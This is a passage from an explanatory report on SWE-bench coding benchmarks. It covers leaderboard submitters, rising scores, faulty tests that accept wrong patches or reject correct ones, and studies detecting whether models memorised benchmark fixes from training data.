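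The same directory lists a score of 40.08% on SWE-bench Pro for SWE-1.5, one of Cognition's own models. This score is for the model, so it does not show what the complete Devin product would achieve. Cognition has also built its own benchmark, FrontierCode, which Anthropic now uses to test new models.

### Who submits to the leaderboards

Devin can be absent because submission is voluntary. Those who do submit can keep their methods private. Martinez and Franch found 178 entries, 79 on Lite and 99 on Verified, from 71 submitters. Companies made up 58% of the submitters, or 78% when university spin-offs and partnerships between companies and universities are included.

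| Type of submitter | Entries on Lite | Entries on Verified | Best score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 32 | 65 | 75.2% |
| Universities | 25 | 20 | 66.6% |
| Universities with companies, and spin-offs | 12 | 11 | 64.6% |
| Open-source communities | 6 | 2 | 70.8% |
| Individual developers | 2 | 0 | none |
| Unknown | 2 | 1 | 41.6% |

Companies with fewer than 50 employees supplied 50 of the entries, more than any other group. One of them, Refact.ai, led Verified in June 2025 with 74.4%. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, then passed it with 75.2%.

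University teams had lower median scores, partly because many submitted early, when models were weaker. The first entries on both leaderboards came from the benchmark's creators.

The scaffold's code is public for 52 of the 99 Verified entries. Entries with closed scaffolds had a higher median score than those with open ones, 50.0% against 44.2%, but the best entry, ByteDance's TRAE, had an open scaffold. TRAE relied on four commercial models, three from Anthropic and one from Google. Only 13 of the 80 systems had an entry in which the scaffold and all the models were open, so that someone with enough hardware could rebuild the whole system. Martinez and Franch could not find out which model was used in 18 of the Verified entries.

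The Verified leaderboard also mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, according to SWE-bench's website. An earlier version of TRAE had three models write patches and a fourth choose among them. Devlo used three models to make its candidate patches more varied, and reached 70.2%. A high rank shows that a system works, but that system may be far more elaborate than the agent a customer would use.

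### The rise at the frontier

The companies that build the models usually publish their own scores at release. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% (GPT-5) to 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) in six months. The two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks because OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500. GPT-5's score on the full set would be between about 71% and 76%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

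Progress then sped up again. All scores in the table are the developers' own, except the first SWE-bench Pro figure. The rows are ordered from the lowest Pro score to the highest. The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 come from a compilation by R&D World (2026).

| Model | Verified | Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | not given | 56.4% |
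| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 81.2% |

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. More than half of that gain had come by December 2025, when GPT-5.2-Codex reached 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). Some of the rise may be due to different scaffolds, because Scale AI obtained the first figure by running GPT-5 in SWE-agent, while the later figures come from the model developers.

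Small gaps between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, ddxgz objects to using scores of 64.3% and 58.6% to rank Opus 4.7 above GPT-5.5. Anthropic had said that some of the tasks showed signs of memorisation, but included them in the published score.

Vals AI's results are the closest thing to a like-for-like series, because it ran nearly every model on all 500 Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 solved 69.0%, Opus 4.5 76.4%, Opus 4.8 88.6% and Opus 5 97.0%. The rise is as steep as in the companies' own figures, so differences in scaffold cannot explain it. Most of the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 5 lies in the harder tasks:

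| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 100% |

High scores have also become cheap. Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task in these tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% for $0.10 per task. Their scores differed by three tasks. With so little room left for improvement, Vals AI stopped testing new models on Verified in September 2026.

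Developers are also moving away from Verified. The highest Verified score that R&D World traced to a developer's own document is 95.5%, for Claude Mythos 5. GMagazine reports 96.0% for Opus 5, and the Pro score it gives for that model matches the one Anthropic published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has no Verified score in its summary of results, but it reports the highest Pro score, 81.2%, averaged over five trials.

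OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes neither Verified nor Pro. For coding, it lists two newer benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2.

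## Tests that reject correct patches and accept wrong ones

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own patches. They knew how their code worked, and reviewers read it too, so the tests only had to confirm that one particular change fixed the issue. The benchmark uses the same tests to judge any patch an agent writes for that issue, and they can be too lenient or too strict for this purpose.

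A false pass is a wrong patch that the grader accepts, usually because the tests never try the case in which it breaks. A false fail is a correct patch that the grader rejects, usually because the tests check a detail that the issue leaves open, such as the name of a function or the wording of an error message. False passes raise an agent's score and false fails lower it. With each quantity expressed as a share of all tasks:

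`true rate = resolve rate − false passes + false fails`

Even if the two errors cancel out on average, they can still distort a ranking, because lenient tests may raise one agent's score more than another's while strict tests lower the other's.

### Wrong patches that pass

A task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how a wrong patch can pass the tests. The issue asks for `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data points, to handle missing values. In the project's own test, the incomplete points lack both their x and y values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that deletes missing values from the x and y lists separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. Both lists lose the same points in the test, so the patch passes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test with seven points, one of which lacks only its x value. IBM's patch is left with six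 x values and seven y values, so it raises an error. The gold patch drops the incomplete point and fits the curve to the other six.

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues looked for such cases by hand. They studied SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose published results listed 286 of the 2,294 original tasks as solved. The test logs confirmed 251 of these, and three reviewers compared each of those patches with the gold patch.

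| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solution stated in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Change in a different file or function from the gold patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |

Aleithan and colleagues blamed weak tests for the wrong, incomplete and misplaced fixes, which together make up 31.08% of the patches. When they removed these and the patches with a stated solution, the agent's resolve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

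That drop overstates the effect of weak tests. The lower rate counts only 91 patches, so it also excludes the 35 successes that the logs did not confirm. A patch that follows a suggestion in the issue can still be correct, like the one for django-11099, and an agent does not ordinarily see the comments. Subtracting only the 78 patches attributed to weak tests would leave 208 solved tasks, or 9.1%.

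Some of the labels are also open to question. One patch labeled wrong was meant to add reverse iteration to a Django class for ordered sets. Aleithan and colleagues rejected it because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should give the same result.

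Yu, Zhu and colleagues automated most of this work. Their system uses GPT-4o to choose where a new test belongs and to write it, then runs the test on both the gold patch and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two people with experience in software testing decide whether the original tests were inadequate. The researchers found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in Verified and 23 in Lite.

They also found a fault in the grader's parser, a small program that extracts test names and results from the test log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next. In those cases, the parser recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. The lists of required tests contained errors in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks.

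With the new tests and a repaired parser, Yu, Zhu and colleagues relabelled 345 passing patches as wrong, 169 of them in Verified. Individual scores changed little. The leading agent on Verified, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with devlo, an agent that had been 0.8 points behind. Even so, 11 of the 45 entries on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite changed rank.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a larger effect. They examined 877 passing patches on Verified from three agents, including OpenHands. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran each project's other tests. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one test that the gold patch passed. For OpenHands, 19 of 265 patches failed, which lowers its score from 53.0% to 49.2%.

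They then used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. To rule out chance, they ran each test 20 times with each patch. About 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one such test.

A difference in behaviour is not necessarily a mistake, so Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of these patches by hand:

- **Wrong (22 patches).** In one sympy task, the library refused to create an ordinary point when automatic evaluation was off, wrongly complaining of imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points now worked, but so did points with coordinates that really were imaginary.
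- **Correct (4 patches).** In two of these cases, the new test used input for which the program has no defined behaviour.
- **Undecidable (51 patches).** In one matplotlib task, a figure could not be saved to a file because of an attribute called `canvas`. The agent's patch leaves that attribute empty when the figure is loaded again, while the gold patch keeps it available. Nothing in the issue settles which is right.

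From this sample they estimated that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If all the undecidable patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found a figure between these two. It used a language model to write tests for code that the gold patch affects but the existing tests never run. The model then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on Verified, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The tests from *UTBoost* had lowered the same agent's score by only one point.

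The new tests can also be unfair. In one Django task, the database password must be passed through an environment variable, a setting that one program hands to another and that can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text. The original test tries only a text password, so Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that is not text, such as a number. This exposed 25 patches that lack the conversion. But their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so these patches are wrong only if Django should support such passwords. Yu, Cao and colleagues instructed the model to loosen any test that was tied too closely to the gold patch. But Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide two thirds of their cases even by hand, so the model probably did not judge all of its cases correctly.

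### Correct patches that fail

False fails are harder to prove than false passes. One input that breaks a patch proves a false pass, but a patch that fails the tests may actually be wrong, so someone has to judge it against an informal description of the problem.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI concentrated on the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

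- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of the developers' own solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked functions the task description never asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asks for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' solution includes a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

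`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

If the agent's patch has no function of that name in that file, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the test file. The diagram may be what the user wanted, but no test checks it. The issue does not contain the name `get_annotation`, so an agent can only guess it. The task still passed both the original filter for such names and OpenAI's later screening.

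The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too wide. The task concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which finds numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as `a` when divided by `p`. If `a` is a multiple of `p`, 0 is always an answer, but the function left it out. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. An agent can fix this by adding a check for that one case.

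The developers' pull request closed three issues at once and made the function work when `p` is composite (not prime). The agent sees the text of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described in that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which o3 did not solve consistently. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are less likely to have overly strict tests, because o3 solved them consistently.

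Earlier estimates were lower. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of Agentless inspected the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and found that 10% of the issues lacked necessary information, such as a required name or exact string. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

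Brand and Denain meant 10% as an upper limit and judged strictly, rejecting one task because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI still found more faulty tasks in its audit. It looked at more of the benchmark and had at least six engineers read each task, which gave it more chances to notice a fault.

Later models have solved most of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of Verified and failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the developers would do, or the fixes may have been in its training data, which is how OpenAI interpreted GPT-5.2's success on 31 such tasks.

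### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to each issue, along with the names of any new functions the tests call, to try to prevent unfair tests. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and audited it in July.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined them. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and to earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

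The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests. The engineers chose them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

One task involves converting the entries of a table of contents to text. The instructions specify the spacing down to the character and give examples, but the hidden test requires one more space at the start:

```
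Instructions:  " | Chapter 1 | 1"
Hidden test:   "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

An agent fails the task if it follows the instructions exactly. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

The start-up Datacurve had already questioned SWE-bench Pro's grader in May 2026, when it released a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, the grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

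The phrase "of the time" is ambiguous. The 24% could be a share of the correct patches, of the failed attempts or of all attempts. Datacurve's overall error rate of 32% settles the question. If each figure were a share of its own group of patches, the overall rate would be an average of the two and could not exceed 24%. The two figures add up to 32.5%, so they must be shares of all attempts. For an agent with a score of 60%, the correction is therefore:

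`60 − 8.5 + 24 = 75.5%`

This works only for an agent with roughly average error rates. If an agent scores 80%, the grader has rejected only 20% of its patches, so 24% of its patches cannot be false fails. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because it covers only 30 tasks and attempts at the same task are graded by the same faulty tests.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison, and some prompts in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, are ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts leave out a requirement that the reference solution meets and most passing attempts ignore. Whether a pass on those tasks is deserved depends on how the judge reads the prompt. Still, OpenAI's later audit supports Datacurve's main point that SWE-bench Pro often rejects correct patches.

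Scale AI then reviewed all 731 tasks in its benchmark. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues reported that they had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. They counted each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions omit | False fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | False fails | 10 | 5 |
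| Faulty grading files or test environment | False fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | False passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Various | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But about half of them had their main defect in the grading files or the test environment. Excluding these and the "other" group leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The two teams may not have flagged the same tasks.

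In one repaired task, the agent has to make vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, list the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions said to use the folder's name when an application's name is unreadable, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. The new instructions say to remove the `.app` ending. One removed task was to add a cache, a store for data that a program expects to need again. Its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

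Dan and colleagues had engineers review the suspect tasks and correct the instructions, leaving the tests almost entirely unchanged. After each correction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the new instructions. They accepted the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests themselves were wrong, they usually removed the task.

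Claude Opus 5 solves 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Anthropic had reported 79.2% on the original 731, or about 579 tasks. The model now solves more tasks from a smaller set, even though it can no longer reach the internet during the test, so the faulty tasks probably caused most of its earlier failures.

The new instructions may also have made some tasks easier, because they state more of what the maintainers would want, which a developer reading the original issue has to work out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats solving an original issue and solving an edited specification as different conditions, and recommends that benchmarks state where added requirements came from.

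### Finding faulty tasks automatically

Expert review takes about an hour of work and costs about $100 per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026). The paper presents ExLabel, a system that learns from existing human reviews. For each reviewed task, a language model predicts whether the description is clear and the tests are adequate, compares its answer with the human verdict, and writes down a general lesson. For a new task, the system retrieves the lessons from similar cases.

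One Django task was to phase out a feature called `length_is`. Its test requires a warning with an exact wording that the issue does not give. The model judged the test adequate when it had no lessons from earlier cases, but changed its verdict after the system supplied the lesson that tests should not require details the task leaves out.

ExLabel wrongly rejected 3.3% of the clear descriptions and 15.1% of the adequate tests. Losing 15% of the good tasks may be acceptable when filtering thousands to train a model, but it is a large loss for a benchmark of 500. The real error rate could be higher, because the trial used only tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed.

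Aggarwal and Hu (2026) focused on tests that are too strict in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, but not the gold patch. Each model rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject any reasonable correct fix. A task counted as faulty only if both models gave it a 3 or a 4. On tasks already known to be faulty or good, this method caught 100 of the 112 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 good ones.

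It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-bench Pro (35%) when applied to the whole benchmarks. One of the Verified tasks involves a Django date form field that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. Stopping the crash is the only requirement in the issue, but the test also requires the field to return the exact text `0-0-0`. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

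The 23% is higher than OpenAI's 16% partly because Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if even one reasonable fix would fail, however few developers would write it. The four tasks that the models wrongly flagged do contain arbitrary requirements, such as an exact error message, but nearly all the leading agents met them. This supports the idea that agents can pass some unfair tests by making the same choices as the developers.

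To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect requirements. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions to Verified, and 61% of them passed.

Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu did the same with tasks that neither model had flagged. When the model had to relax one requirement in each of these tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few from each, and in four of the tasks the patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

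If all the newly passing patches were correct, a typical leading submission would gain 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* would lower the scores of the 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. Making both corrections would lower a typical score by between 5 and 6 points. But Aggarwal and Hu's 9 points is an upper limit, and the tests in *SWE-ABS* may be stricter than the issues justify. If false passes instead account for 6.4 points, as Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated, the two corrections together would raise a typical score. It is therefore unclear whether faulty tests make Verified scores too high or too low.

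## Solutions remembered from training

A model that knows how the developers fixed a bug can pass even an unfair test. A model that has seen a later version of pylint, for example, may know the function name `get_annotation`, which the test for pylint-4551 requires. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and many companies train their models on public code, so contamination is hard to avoid.

Its effect depends on what the model saw:

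| Material in the training data | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The repository before the fix | The project's layout and the names of its files and functions |
| Later versions of the repository | The fixed code, without any sign that it fixed something |
| Release notes and documentation | The names and behaviour of new features |
| The issue | The symptoms of the bug, and sometimes a suggested fix |
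| The pull request with the gold patch | The exact change and its tests |
| The benchmark file | The issue, gold patch and tests together, under the task's ID |

A programmer who has worked on Django for years also knows its layout, which helps with any new Django bug, whereas knowing a gold patch helps with only one task. It is hard to tell from a model's answers which kind of knowledge it used, because the same lines of code appear in several places in the training data.

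The most direct check is to search the training data, but few companies publish theirs. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search by Zhou and colleagues, who found duplicates of 10.6% of the Verified tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code. For most other models, researchers have to infer from a model's output what its training data contained.

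### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and an issue's text, and asked each model to identify the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. Some issues mention file paths or import statements, so Liang and colleagues also calculated the results without those issues.

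| Tasks | Range for the ten models | OpenAI's o3 | o3, issues without paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 60–76% | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 57–71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects (217) | 43–59% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects (245) | 46–56% | 55% | 47% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the maximum for the other projects, but its chart shows 56%.

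Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember individual tasks and also favour the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The results support the first conclusion better. The models did about as well on newer issues from the 12 projects as on issues from projects outside the benchmark, which would be unlikely if familiarity with the 12 projects were the main cause of their high scores. They did worse on the newer issues than on the old ones, as they would if they had seen the old ones in training. But the newer issues could also be harder, and some files may have moved since the models were trained. The small gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI had removed vague issues from Verified.

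Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added a second version that also gave the model a list of the repository's files. They compared results on Verified with results on two batches of recent tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark, and on 500 issues from five other Python projects. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file.

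| Tasks | Issue only | Issue and list of files |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 34.0% | 74.0% |
| Five other projects (500) | 43.0% | 68.6% |

With the list, the model did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified. Its advantage on Verified without the list therefore came from knowing the file names, which an agent can look up with a single command. File names do not fully explain the gap for the five other projects, where 15 points remained.

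Prathifkumar and colleagues also report that the models named every changed file almost six times as often on Verified as on the five other projects. The comparison favours Verified because most of its gold patches change only one file.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code itself. They removed the functions that the gold patch changes, then gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also appeared in the developers' fixed version. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

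Developers usually leave most of a function unchanged when they fix a bug, so much of this overlap could come from the old code. Liang and colleagues checked which version each answer resembled more. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few percentage points closer to the fixed version. On newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the unfixed version. The difference is small, but it suggests that the models had seen the fixed code for the older tasks, which they could have found in any later release of the project.

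In a third test, the model received only the lines before a changed passage and had to continue them. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so they have no comparison with tasks the models cannot have seen.

### Questioning a model until it recites the fix

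For each Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then 15 turns to extract details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change its questions, the tested model's instructions and the opening words of the tested model's answer. After each turn, another model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Because GPT-5 had the solution, OpenAI also checked for hints that gave too much away.

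OpenAI published one striking example for each model but did not report how many tasks each model recalled. The examples also show different kinds of memory.

Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task ID django-11099 (the username bug) and asked for the task text and patch. It produced both corrected patterns and the right line numbers. The patterns began with `^`, as in the gold patch, rather than the `\A` that Grosse had suggested in the issue, so the model seems to have memorized the fix better than the issue. This does not prove that the benchmark file was in its training data, because the task ID contains the GitHub pull request number and the model could have learned the fix from the pull request.

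Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a task from the astronomy library astropy, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. OpenAI counts this as recall of the gold patch, but it proves only that the model remembered the old code. The gold patch deletes the quoted lines, so they were in the repository before the fix, and the question had already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

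**GPT-5.2** received part of the issue title for django-11451, in which Django queries its database even when a login has no username. The corrected code reads:

```
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The developers added the last two lines. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model recalled only the wording of those lines and put them first. In that position they would reject any login that supplies the name under another label, such as an email address, because the code would stop before looking there. Those logins worked before the patch.

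Questioning of this kind can prove that a model has seen benchmark material, but not that it hasn't, since a different question might have worked. It also cannot show that the model uses what it remembers when solving a task normally. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch.

### Revealing the issue in stages and disguising the repository

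In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people question the model about each Verified issue. They divided the issue into pieces and revealed them one round at a time, from general to specific, starting with only the task's ID and a few pieces. After each round, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct details it had not yet been given. They distinguished recall of files or function names, of the idea behind the fix, and of the actual patch or tests.

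Every model showed what Chen and colleagues call clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% is hard to interpret because it includes correct file names, and models tested by Liang and colleagues named the right file for about half of the issues even in projects outside the benchmark. The 18% is stronger evidence, although a model can sometimes work out a one-line fix from a detailed issue. Chen and colleagues did not ask the same questions about new tasks, which would have shown how often a good guess can be mistaken for recall.

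Their main experiment tested whether an agent's familiarity with a repository affects its score. They changed the appearance of each repository without changing what the program does, and ran mini-SWE-agent on both versions. They reworded the issue, reordered functions within files, rewrote the code near the bug, and replaced the project's own names throughout, so Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names so the tests still worked.

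| Version of the Verified tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's score, that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

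The new names caused most of the drop in performance, and the agents spent over 80% of their extra actions exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch. The agents could probably no longer use what they knew about where things are in Django, which is knowledge of the repository rather than of the fix. But a remembered patch would also be harder to use under new names, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

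The disguise might also make any repository harder to understand, since good names help a reader who has never seen the code. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence by itself, because a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could have offset a drop that small. The number of actions is more convincing evidence. It rose by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the new tasks, so most of the extra work on Verified probably came from lost familiarity.

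### Repeating a task in separate sessions

A model that recites a memorised patch should give the same answer every time, while a model that works out a solution should vary. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, used this idea to test Claude Opus 4.6 on nine Verified tasks. The model attempted each task five times in separate sessions, seeing only the issue. Song then calculated a contamination score:

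`score = 0.5 × G + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.2 × (1 − S)`

`G` is the average similarity to the gold patch, `D` measures how much the five patches differ from one another, and `S` measures how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. For django-11099, the five patches were identical and `G` was 0.911, so the score was 0.456 + 0.3 + 0.2, or about 0.956. Song treated a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of recall.

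Three tasks reached that level. In django-11451 and django-11099, the model wrote the same patch five times without any analysis. It later solved both tasks in all five attempts with the repository available. In astropy-7606, the five patches were almost identical to each other but different from the gold patch, and they failed. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion.

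Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for the astropy task on which Opus 4.5 had reproduced the deleted lines. Song concludes that a task can be contaminated for one version of a model and not for the next. But Opus 4.5 had reproduced only the old code, so it also may never have memorized the fix.

Song reports that the scores perfectly separate recalled tasks from the rest, but this result was guaranteed because Song used the score to sort the tasks into the two groups. A more serious problem is that models also give identical answers to easy tasks. The issue for django-11099 nearly states the fix, so a model with no memory of the task could well write the same two lines five times. The three tasks that Song chose as uncontaminated examples had each been solved by fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards. A fair test would compare suspected tasks with equally simple ones that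 are newer than the model.

### Comparing patches with the gold patch

Researchers can also look for copied text in the patches that agents submit. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for its own benchmark, which includes 70 tasks based on real pull requests that involve refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. For each passing patch, the study divided the number of lines added by both the agent's patch and the gold patch by the number added by either. Identical patches would score 1. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4.

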